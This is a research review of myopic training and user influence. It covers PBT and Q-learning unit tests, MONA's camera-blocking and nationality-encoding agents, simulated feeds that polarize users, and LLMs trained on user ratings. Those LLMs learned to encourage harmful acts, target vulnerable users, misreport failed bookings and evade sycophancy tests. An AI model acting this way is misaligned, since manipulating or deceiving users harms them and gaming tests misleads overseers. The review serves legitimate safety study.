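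In the prediction test, an outlier can outrank a learner that has settled on the correct prediction. A learner with a high learning rate adjusts strongly to each new value of $y_2$, so its prediction will sometimes be above 0.5 by chance. If $\sigma^2 = 1$ and the prediction stays just above 0.5 for the last two steps of the interval, its expected error at the ranking is about 1.25, while a learner that has correctly settled on $(0, 0)$ has an error of 2. The outer loop then overwrites the correct learner with the outlier. Context swapping, a remedy that rotates the learners among copies of the environment, reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level without PBT.

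### Selection over a longer time scale

Krueger and colleagues proposed two mechanisms behind these failures, and tested each with an algorithm that had only one of them.

One mechanism is that the outer loop can judge a learner over a longer period than the inner loop does. To test it, they replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE learner that maximized the sum of rewards over the last $T$ steps. Suppose an agent switches from always defecting to always cooperating at the start of such an interval. It loses $T/2$ in immediate rewards and gains $T - 1$ from its earlier cooperation, because the benefit of the last cooperative act arrives after the interval ends. The net change is

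$$(T - 1) - \frac{T}{2} = \frac{T}{2} - 1.$$

For $T = 1$ this is a loss of 1/2, and for $T = 10$ it is a gain of 4. Consistent with this arithmetic, the REINFORCE outer loop produced cooperation in the experiments only when $T$ was greater than 1. Strong enough selection on later rewards can therefore undo the inner loop's myopia, even when no learners are copied.

However, PBT also produced cooperation at $T = 1$, when it ranked learners on the reward from a single step, so a longer time scale cannot explain that result.

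### Correlation between this action and the last one

At $T = 1$, PBT compares the scores of different learners rather than the two actions open to each learner. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, because its parameters have barely changed. Learners that consistently cooperate receive 0, while those that consistently defect receive −1/2. Copying the higher scorer therefore spreads cooperation, even though defecting would score higher than cooperating for any given learner on that step.

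A learner that has only just switched to defecting does briefly come out ahead. Krueger and colleagues give the example of five cooperators with no inner training, one of which switches. They trace the first two steps, and applying the same copying rule further gives this sequence, with ties broken arbitrarily:

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 overwrites 2 |
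| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 overwrites 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 overwrites 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 overwrites 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 overwrites 2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 overwrites 2 |

Defection spreads to one other learner and then dies out. From step 7, all five cooperate and receive 0.

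To see whether correlation alone could cause failures, Krueger and colleagues removed the outer loop and used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action brings, and this estimate is called a Q-value. In this version, each Q-value was the average of all rewards that had followed that action. The agent chose the action with the higher Q-value, except on 10% of steps, when it picked at random to explore.

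If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the Q-values would be the column averages in the reward table, 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would learn to defect. But consecutive actions usually match, so the rewards for defecting twice (−1/2) and cooperating twice (0) carry more weight, which favors cooperation.

The agent takes its preferred action 95% of the time, since half of its random picks also land on it. While its preference stays the same, the rewards average out as follows:

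| Preferred action | Average reward for defecting | Average reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Defect | −0.45 | −0.95 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating in both rows, but its average reward drops by 0.9 once the agent prefers it. This produces a cycle. While the agent prefers to cooperate, its occasional random defections mostly earn 1/2, so the Q-value of defecting rises until it exceeds that of cooperating. The agent then defects repeatedly. The first defection after cooperating earns 1/2, but each later one earns −1/2, which lowers the Q-value of defecting again. Meanwhile, the agent rarely cooperates, so the Q-value of cooperating hardly changes. Once the Q-value of defecting falls below it, the agent goes back to cooperating and the cycle repeats, so the two Q-values soon meet again whichever is ahead.

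In three of the first five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. In these runs both Q-values stayed near −0.07, which fits the reward table. If the average rewards for the two actions are equal, they must also equal the agent's overall average reward, $-(1-c)/2$, which is −0.07 when the agent cooperates 86% of the time. In the runs that ended in defection, the Q-values were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, close to the second row above.

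In a larger set of 30 runs, which included the first five, only 10 agents mostly cooperated, and even then only with a special start. The researchers gave each agent an artificial memory of receiving −1/2 for defecting twice, and set its first state as though it had just cooperated. Without a start of this kind, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a learner can keep acting to increase later rewards while giving them no weight, but it is poor evidence that Q-learners usually do.

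Cooperation also continued when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, though they had no proof that it would last forever. A theorem in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why the agents never settled on always cooperating. The theorem covers Q-learning and related methods in problems where the outcome depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. Such a learner can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. The unit test is similar to these problems because the previous action comes from nearly the same policy as the current one. Always defecting is ratifiable there, but always cooperating is not, because a reliable cooperator would gain 1/2 by defecting. Bell and colleagues also found cases in which a learner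 normally cannot converge at all.

### The same cycle in pricing algorithms

Economists studying whether pricing software could keep prices high without an agreement between firms found a closely related mechanism. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyzes pairs of Q-learners that play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. The algorithms explore independently and have no strategy for rewarding or punishing a rival, yet they can spend most of their time cooperating.

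The cause is again an outdated estimate. During mutual cooperation, both algorithms form a good estimate of what cooperating earns. When one starts to defect, the other soon follows, and the estimated value of defecting falls for both. They now seldom try cooperating, so their estimate of its value still reflects the earlier, better period and eventually leads them to cooperate again. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. They showed that it disappears if an algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. If an agent in the unit test could work out what the other action would have earned and update both Q-values at every step, each update would reflect that defecting earns 1/2 more.

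It is disputed whether such cooperation lasts. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024; latest version August 2026) studied Q-learners that do not condition their choices on past play, in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. They proved that, with enough exploration, only the competitive outcome is stable in the long run. Reaching it can take extremely long when the discount factor is high, and less time when it is low. This gives some reason to doubt that cooperation would last indefinitely at a discount factor of 0. But the theorem doesn't settle the question for the unit test, because it concerns two players whose learning rates do not shrink toward zero. Krueger's agent faces its own past choices and averages over all its experience, so each new reward has less effect than the one before.

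Changing the algorithm can also change the outcome when the payoffs stay the same. In one pricing game, Q-learners typically end up charging more than the competitive price. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports simulations of this game in which two no-regret methods reliably reached the competitive price. The paper also proves that the no-regret property alone does not guarantee this result, because it is compatible with arbitrarily high prices.

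### Later tests of myopic training

The unit tests use learners with only one or two adjustable numbers. *MONA* tests myopic training on a much larger learner, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, in two-step tasks where the first step could set up an undeserved reward in the second. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained one set of models to maximize total reward over both steps and another to maximize only the reward for the current step, using the same rewards for both sets.

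In a programming task, the model first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote tests that were correct but so simple that bad code passed. Under myopic training, its code scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, more thorough set. In a second task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more or less favorably depending on nationality, which let it infer the nationality when deciding on the loan. After myopic training, changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

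Myopic optimization worked in both tasks but failed when the reward was changed. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen model made the decision, and the result counted toward the reward for the rewriting step. The optimization still covered one step at a time, but the model again hid nationality in the tone of its summaries because the reward for the first step now included the outcome of the second.

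The same thing can happen in a recommender whose immediate reward already includes later behavior, as Pinterest's does, so a discount factor of 0 is weak evidence that a system is myopic.

An agent's horizon also affects whether it acts on the incentive. In a third task from *MONA*, an agent moves boxes on a small grid and should push one into a hole. The task ends when a camera detects the box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score twice. Agents with longer horizons learned to do this, but a fully myopic agent did not.

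Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the published results for neural-network agents on this task and found camera-blocking in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and 0.0% under myopic training. The myopic agents relied on an approval signal computed from a policy already known to be good, which a real overseer would not have. Heath replaced it with approval models learned from examples. None of the resulting agents showed the hacking behavior, but the best of them did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. An agent that can barely do its task may avoid cheating only because it has not learned how, so these runs do not establish that learned approval keeps agents from acting on the incentive.

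### From toy problems to working systems

The unit tests show that training on immediate reward is not always enough to stop a learner from investing in later rewards. The same reward also produced different behavior under different algorithms, so the reward alone does not determine which incentives a learner acts on. The tests do not measure how often learners invest this way in real training. Krueger and colleagues placed an easy reward one step away, used as many as 1,000 learners at once, and needed a contrived start to make Q-learning fail.

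Recommender companies use outer layers to evaluate systems on longer-term results. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an A/B test that randomly assigned users to different ranking algorithms built around a long-term reward. The developers refitted each algorithm regularly on new data. Each user stayed with one algorithm for the whole test, so an algorithm that had changed its users would still be serving them when the benefits arrived. When a company keeps the version with the best long-term results, its choice resembles one round of PBT with a long interval, but the selection is far weaker because the company compares only a few versions at a time.

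The outer layer can also be part of the product. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, 2024) describes a system that combines predictions of users' short-term behavior to optimize their long-term satisfaction. Someone who inspected only the predictions would conclude that the system was myopic.

Training may also fail to produce myopia in ways that the unit tests do not cover. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests that a model trained only on historical data might start to influence outcomes after deployment, if it generalizes from its training and knows that its predictions have effects. *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition, which concerns what a system is internally trying to achieve. An episode, the unit of behavior that a reward covers, may also be longer than developers think. *Scheming AIs* (2023) warns that editing an episode's rewards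 afterward may inadvertently extend the period over which a model has reason to plan.

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post by one of the unit tests' designers, proposes testing language models with the prisoner's dilemma. Simply describing the game in a prompt would give results that are hard to interpret, since the answer may depend on the wording, and a model that cooperates may only be imitating the far-sighted people in its training data. The post therefore recommends fine-tuning the model on the game with myopic reinforcement learning and treating persistent cooperation as a serious warning. Even then, a capable model might recognize the test, because its training data probably include the paper that introduced it.

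## Simulated recommenders that shift their users' interests

Unlike the unit tests, simulated recommenders include artificial users. Researchers write rules for how these users respond to what they see, and a learner chooses what to show them. If the users then change, the rules may make them change whatever the recommender does, or the recommender may have learned to change them because doing so raises its score. Judging what a simulation shows about the incentive to change users requires separating these two causes.

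### A news site that can lose its readers or change them

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty score that determines how often its members visit and a set of interests that determines what they click on. One user arrives at each step. A small neural network receives the user's type, predicts which article the user will choose, and puts one type of article in the top position. It then learns from the user's actual choice by supervised training, with no reward for anything that happens later.

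If $g$ is the loyalty of the visitor's type and $w$ is that type's interest in the top article, each visit changes both:

$$g \leftarrow g + 0.03\,w, \qquad w \leftarrow w + 0.003.$$

The first rule produces covariate shift, because user types that like what they see come back more often. The second produces concept shift. It imitates the illusory truth effect, so interest in the top article rises even if the user ignores it. The simulation then rescales the type's interests so that gaining one interest weakens the others.

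The chance that the next visitor belongs to a given type is proportional to $e^g$, where $g$ is the type's loyalty. A type with an interest of 1 in the articles it sees gains 3 points of loyalty over 100 visits. That makes it about 20 times as likely to visit as a type whose loyalty has not changed, and the extra visits raise its loyalty further. After a few hundred steps, a single type usually made up the whole audience.

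Krueger and colleagues stress that this shift is built into the simulation. They tested whether population-based training (PBT) would add to it. They ran 20 learners in parallel, each on its own copy of the site with the same initial users. In the PBT condition, the outer loop copied the most accurate learners over the least accurate every ten steps. It didn't tune any settings, so copying was the only difference from ordinary training. They repeated the experiment 20 times, using the same random seeds with and without PBT.

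With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more in total. Faster learning might explain some of this, since a recommender that predicts its readers well will show them more of what they like and so raise their loyalty sooner. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared learners at the same accuracy. PBT learners had caused more shift than ordinary learners above about 60% accuracy, and less below it. The researchers concluded that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that PBT reveals.

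The 60% figure should not be carried over to other settings. It is hard to reconcile with the published equations, under which no learner could correctly predict more than about a quarter of clicks, so the code probably scales up the interests before turning them into choices. The result also depends on the rates of change. It held when the audience started out roughly evenly mixed and loyalty shifted faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues suspect that if interests change too abruptly, learners have to keep relearning their predictions, and the outer loop has less opportunity to select for influence. Context swapping, which had worked in the unit tests, did not noticeably reduce the shift here.

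### A political feed that learns to provoke

PBT is an unusual way to train a recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, with a discount factor of 0.999. Their simulated feed shows a user 30 posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A click earns one point. The feed's only information about the user is how many posts from each source it has shown and how many the user clicked.

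Training used five users, who start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Simulated users on the left and right become more partisan when they see the other side's posts. Each right-wing post shown to a left-wing user multiplies that user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, and the same happens in reverse for right-wing users. Centrist users don't react this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped every click probability at 75% because it seemed unrealistic for a user to click on everything from their own side.

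Whether provocation increases total clicks depends on the size of that factor. Suppose the feed has already identified the user as the strong-left one. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. If each right-wing post multiplied the chance of a left-wing click by 1.1, seven of them would raise it from 40% to the cap. Those seven would get only 0.7 clicks, but the other 23 posts, all left-wing, would get 17.25, for a total of about 18. With a factor of 1.02, the same plan would get about 11.3 clicks, fewer than with no provocation. The break-even factor is about 1.026.

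The feed doesn't know at the start which user it has, and the policy it learned for left-leaning users had three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist posts, and the user's responses indicated where they stood.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, although they got few clicks.
3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the user was now more likely to click on.

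For right-leaning users it did the reverse. The centrist received posts that matched their original preferences. No post can harden a centrist's preferences, so provocation would only lose clicks, and the learned policy did not provoke the centrist. The same three phases appeared with users who were not part of training, including one who clicked on half of all left-wing posts and 5% of everything else.

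Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with two others. One chose posts at random throughout. The other chose the first ten posts at random and then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate so far. This second policy performed about as well as the learned one. Kasirzadeh and Evans find the result more worrying for that reason, because retraining kept leading to the manipulative policy even though a policy that doesn't aim to manipulate could do similarly well. The similar performance also suggests that the incentive to manipulate is fairly weak in this simulation. However, the comparison isn't entirely clean, because ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so the second policy also polarizes its users by accident and benefits from it.

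The experiment uses a simple form of Q-learning that stores a separate value for each situation, because this method is proven to converge to the best policy. A deep network, which industrial systems would use, might have settled on a harmless policy merely because it failed to find one that earned more reward. The choice makes the result easier to interpret but less surprising. Once the rules reward provocation, a method that reliably finds the policy with the highest reward should learn to provoke. The experiment gives little evidence about whether a less reliable learner would find that policy among millions of items.

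### Drift without a strategy

Simulated users can also change a great deal when the recommender has learned nothing about changing them. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a person's preferences and each item as arrows of length 1. The person's rating of an item is the inner product $p \cdot q$, which is 1 if the preference arrow $p$ and the item arrow $q$ point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Seeing an item changes the preferences to

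$$p + \eta\,(p \cdot q)\,q,$$

rescaled to length 1, where $\eta$ sets how impressionable the person is. People move toward items they like and away from items they dislike, an assumption known as *biased assimilation*. Carroll and colleagues gave some of their simulated users similar dynamics.

Suppose a recommender repeatedly shows the same item to someone who initially rates it 0.2, and $\eta$ is 0.1. By Dean and Morgenstern's analysis, the rating climbs to about 0.81 after 20 showings and 0.99 after 40. A recommender in this model can easily get high ratings by finding one item that the person mildly likes and continuing to show it, so high ratings are poor evidence that the system has learned what anyone wanted.

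Preferences drift even when the recommender chooses the best available match for each person. Unless the match is perfect, repeating it pulls the person's preferences toward the item, and people who started with slightly different tastes end up with the same tastes. Dean and Morgenstern call this loss of local variety *mode collapse*. They show that a carefully weighted random mix of items can keep preferences roughly where they were, provided the catalog is rich enough and people become less impressionable over time.

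A recommender that keeps learning can produce a similar effect. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) studies matrix factorization, a common method that describes each user and item by a short list of numbers and uses them to predict whether the user will like the item. The recommender in the paper favors items with high predicted scores and updates its description of the user after each response, without planning ahead.

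Kalimeris and colleagues assumed that people like a promising item more than the system predicts, and an unpromising one less. With a moderately sensitive user, a predicted 62% chance of liking an item corresponds to an actual chance of 79%. If the system corrects its prediction to 79%, the actual chance rises to 85%. The actual chance stays above the prediction, but the gap shrinks with each correction. They proved that, under a mild condition on the catalog, the process can settle only in a state where the user has no preferences. A user who starts with any preference moves away from that state.

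In one simulation, as few as 0.1% of the items were problematic, and the user was initially inclined to like them. The recommender showed that user more and more of them. Acceptable items that resembled the user's initial tastes drew the user's profile toward the problematic items, which then became more likely to appear. The recommender was only correcting its predictions, and nothing in its training rewarded it for leading the user anywhere, although an observer might describe its behavior as luring the user from mild content to worse.

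### Telling the incentive from a side effect

Kasirzadeh and Evans define exploiting user tampering by comparing a policy trained on users who change in response to recommendations with one trained on users whose preferences stay fixed. Researchers with a simulator can distinguish an incentive to shift users from a side effect by running both policies on users who do change. The policy trained on fixed users cannot have learned that changing users increases its reward, so any shift it causes is a side effect. If the policy trained on changing users causes more shift, the extra reflects something it learned from how users change.

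In the political feed, a policy trained on fixed users would gain nothing by continuing to show right-wing posts to someone it had already identified as strongly left-wing, because each one would replace a 40% chance of a click with a 10% chance. The second phase of the learned strategy therefore makes sense only because users' views harden. This conclusion is inferred from the simulation's rules, since neither of the study's two comparison policies was trained on fixed users.

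The recommender of Kalimeris and colleagues, by contrast, would still cause most or all of the shift if it were trained on fixed users. It would still favor the items with the highest scores, and those items would still amplify the preferences of users who can change.

Extra shift does not prove an incentive. The myopic recommender that suggests bebop to heavy swing listeners might speed up the change in their tastes without being rewarded for it. One way to address this is to let users change in both conditions and vary only how the recommender learns, as Krueger and colleagues did with PBT. Kasirzadeh and Evans's feed would allow a simpler comparison, between discount factors of 0.999 and 0.

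In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) gave five recommenders the same simulated user and catalog of 100 items. Each recommender showed the user five items at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking an item changes the user's interest in it by a small amount, and ignoring it changes that interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. The amount varies between items and is negative for some, so the user tires of those by clicking. For the others, interest reinforces itself, so showing an item with a 73% chance of a click will usually raise the user's interest in it, and showing one with a 27% chance will usually lower it.

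The five recommenders differed in what they knew and how they chose:

- One picked items at random.
- Two were bandit algorithms, which learned from clicks while continuing to explore.
- The "Oracle" knew the user's current interests and showed the five highest.
- The "Optimal Oracle" knew how strongly each item reinforces interest and showed the five strongest, which maximizes clicks in the long run.

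Users' interests kept moving further from their starting point under all five recommenders. They moved by far the fastest under the Optimal Oracle, followed by the Oracle, the two bandits, and random choice. The drift under random choice comes from exposure alone. The Oracle's additional drift is a side effect of giving people what they currently like. The further increase under the Optimal Oracle comes from choosing items for their effect on later clicks, which shows how much drift the long-run incentive favors. However, the researchers supplied the reinforcement strengths, so no learner discovered this strategy.

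Jiang and colleagues simulated a catalog that grew steadily, so that fewer items came up repeatedly. Random choice then stopped users' interests from drifting to extremes, while both oracles still produced the drift. They therefore overstate even their own simulation results when they conclude that the user's own dynamics determine whether interests run to extremes, and that a recommender can only speed this up or slow it down.

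A baseline is also needed to interpret more recent simulations. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, started from real Amazon purchase histories. Simulated customers sometimes bought a recommended item and otherwise chose for themselves, and the recommenders were regularly retrained on the resulting purchases. The researchers reported that this loop made individuals' purchases more diverse while concentrating total demand on fewer products.

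The same group changed its interpretation a few months later. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) added listening data from the music service Last.fm and followed eight recommenders over two simulated years. They varied the adoption rate, the share of choices that follow a recommendation. At the end, listeners with higher adoption rates had more diverse habits. But individual diversity had fallen over time at every adoption rate, so the researchers call the apparent gain illusory.

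Simulated people narrowed their habits even at an adoption rate of zero, when they never followed a recommendation, so the recommender cannot be the cause of all the narrowing. A likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which takes 40% of a person's options from their own past favorites and another 40% from items that are popular with everyone. Comparing adoption rates is a more informative way to judge the effect of recommendations, and in the music data this comparison favors the recommenders.

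This comparison better supports the finding that demand becomes more concentrated. With one of the recommenders, the inequality of sales among Amazon products rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did, on a scale from 0 (equal sales) to 1 (only one product sells). The recommender caused this increase, but there is no sign that an incentive was behind it, since these systems learn from past consumption and have no long-term objective.

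### How much follows from the assumed users

An obvious objection to all of these simulations is that their authors decided in advance how users would respond. If the rules make people harden when provoked, it is no great discovery that a recommender can profit by provoking them. The objection gains force from how much the rules disagree. Suppose a left-wing reader sees a right-wing article, dislikes it and doesn't click:

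| Simulation | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Becomes more interested in right-wing articles |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Becomes more likely to click on left-wing articles |
| Jiang and colleagues | Usually becomes less interested in right-wing articles, with no effect on left-wing ones |
| Dean and Morgenstern | Moves away from the right-wing article and toward its opposite |

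The best way for a feed to get more clicks by influencing this reader depends on which rule is true. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule, a feed can gain clicks by showing right-wing articles first. Under the rule from the news site, those articles would weaken the reader's existing interests, so a feed would get more clicks on left-wing articles by showing them from the start.

A smaller change, having users harden only when they click, can remove the incentive altogether. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users harden when a post appears, whether or not they click on it. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, a recommendation directly affects a user's opinion only if the user clicks. The strong-left user clicks on one right-wing post in ten, so a hardening factor of 1.1 per click would average out to 1.01 per post shown. That is below the break-even factor of 1.026, so provocation would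 reduce total clicks and Q-learning would not be rewarded for it.

In reply, Krueger and colleagues claim only that adding PBT increased the shift when the users' rules were held constant. They call their news site an extremely crude representation of reality and do not offer it as evidence that news sites change their readers. The objection doesn't undermine this comparison, but the result depends on rates of change, so it would not hold for every kind of user.

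Kasirzadeh and Evans say they wanted an environment in which users could become polarized, to test whether a learner would exploit this, and did not try to reproduce polarization in detail. Their rules specify how users respond to an opposing post, but they don't specify the strategy of identifying a user's leaning, provoking them with opposing posts and then switching to posts from their own side. The learner found that strategy from clicks, and did not use it on centrists. This is a fair answer to the objection that the conclusion was built into the simulation. It shows that a learner can find such a strategy when one increases clicks, but not whether any would do so with real people.

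They also defend the hardening rule as a realistic kind of effect, citing research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues in which exposure to opposing views on social media could increase political polarization. The simulation depends on a more specific effect, in which provoked people click more often on their own side's posts, by enough to make up for the clicks lost while provoking them, all within a session of 30 posts. People could become firmer in their opinions without clicking more.

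*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that researchers can borrow users' dynamics from existing theories or estimate them from data. The simulations above mostly borrow from theory. Even Barlacchi and colleagues, who start from real purchases and listening histories, assume a rule for what people choose on their own. Estimating the dynamics from data would answer part of the objection, but the data would have to show how the same people respond to different recommendations.

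Kalimeris and colleagues came closest to a test with real users. They identified Facebook users for whom more than a quarter of the videos they were shown over a week probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For 37,000 of these users, they cut the ranking scores of such videos to a tenth, and they left the feed unchanged for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively fewer of the videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The experiment did not measure whether users' taste for the videos had grown before the change or faded after it, so it does not test the assumption that exposure amplifies preferences.

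## Language models trained on users' approval

A chatbot has more ways to earn a good rating than a recommender does, because it writes its own replies instead of choosing among items that other people made. Some companies train the language models behind their chatbots partly on users' approval. They deploy a model, record which replies people liked, adjust the model to make such replies more probable, and deploy it again. The language model is the policy, a reply is an action, and a thumbs-up, heart or other sign of approval is the reward.

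*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's chatbot on users' approval and traces the approach to recommenders that learn from clicks and likes. Companies can update such models as often as YouTube updates its recommender. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model that engineers at the software company Cursor retrain on users' responses and redeploy as often as every five hours.

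### How chatbots differ from feeds

A chatbot can reassure, argue, instruct or misstate a fact in words that fit one person's situation, whereas a feed can do this only if someone has already made a suitable item.

The reward for a chatbot's reply usually comes from that reply or the same conversation, whereas a recommender may serve someone for years. Chatbot training is therefore less likely to favor strategies that bring rewards later, but it doesn't remove the incentive to influence users. A whole reply counts as one action, like Everitt and colleagues' series of posts, so its opening can change the reader's mind before they rate the reply.

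A chatbot typically uses one model for all its users, and its only information about each of them comes from the conversation and perhaps some stored notes. Training on one person's ratings can therefore affect its replies to anyone who writes in a similar way.

Suppose a man who is trying to quit smoking asks a chatbot whether one cigarette would matter, and it tells him to go ahead. He may give the reply a thumbs-up because he already wanted permission. The reply may also change his behavior, if he smokes that evening when he otherwise wouldn't have. After months of such replies, he may no longer want to quit. Only this last change is an induced preference shift, and counting thumbs-up can't distinguish it from the other cases.

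### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns when users' approval is sometimes easy to exploit. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

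The training method was an iterated form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO learns from separate examples of good and bad replies, so it doesn't need two replies to the same prompt. This suits thumbs-up data, because users normally rate one reply at a time. Each round had four steps:

1. The current model talked with simulated users.
2. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative.
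3. KTO made replies like the positive ones more probable and replies like the negative ones less probable.
4. The updated model started the next round.

They used four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as drink or steal | Encourage it | Approval from users as they are |
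| Booking assistance | A booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking | Approval, and attempts to change what users do |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks and encourage it | What users do |
| Political questions | The user reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | Approval from users as they are |

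Harmful replies emerged within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist wanted to sell medication from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model praised the plan and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. The original model had almost always behaved well, except in some action-advice conversations. KTO training could reach better-rated replies only through random variation. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, so the result was not limited to Llama.

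The action-advice setting comes closest to a recommender that gains by changing its users. A simulator estimated how likely the user was to take the harmful action after hearing the advice. Users who took it had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher, so the model could raise its reward by changing what they did. Williams and colleagues built this link between harmful actions and higher ratings into the setting and call it unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can learn to use such a link, but it does not show that real users behave this way.

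The researchers did not measure a lasting change in preferences in any of the settings, so they call the behavior "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper changes to the user, such as to their values.

They also tried optimizing over horizons of up to 10 steps, since manipulation should in theory earn more reward over longer periods. Harmful behavior did not increase significantly compared with horizons of one or two steps. Training was unstable at the longer horizons, and they attribute the null result to a weak optimizer. Their positive results therefore concern influence that increases reward within one or two exchanges, and don't show that a language model can learn a longer plan, such as the strategy of provoking users and then pleasing them in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated feed.

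### Targeting two users in a hundred

Because many people would object to a therapy chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs, Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into a vulnerable group, who rewarded such encouragement, and a group who rewarded sound advice. The model received notes about each user, which suggested that the vulnerable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while treating nearly everyone else appropriately.

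A hypothetical example shows why such a small group can be enough. Suppose vulnerable users rate harmful encouragement 9 and sound advice 6, while other users rate them 2 and 8.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 7.96 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average by only 0.06, but it doesn't lower the average for the other 98%, because the model can tell from the notes who is vulnerable. If the vulnerable group were smaller, the gain would shrink but not become a loss. If the model couldn't tell the groups apart, encouragement would raise the average only when a user was more than two-thirds likely to be vulnerable.

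In further tests, half of the users were vulnerable, and the researchers changed the clues to which users these were. In one version, the only difference was favorite color, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described gullibility. In another version, all users began with the same information, so only their later messages could reveal their group. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Targeting can therefore harm people outside the target group when the clues are weak. It also doesn't require the model to represent vulnerability as such, since a favorite color was enough.

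### Safeguards that hid or redirected the behavior

Mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training had little effect on harmful behavior in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the models' scores on standard tests, making the models look safer than they were.

The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to make the trip. It learned this even though the filter had access to the tool's errors and instructions to treat hiding them as deception.

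In therapy conversations and political questions, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model could still learn to produce harmful replies from the borderline cases that remained.

Standard tests often missed the change. One sycophancy test checks whether a model alters its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one. Another checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it. Training often had no effect on scores on these tests or on a test for toxic language. When only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the scores matched those of the original model. This would be expected if the harmful behavior depended on clues that the tests didn't contain.

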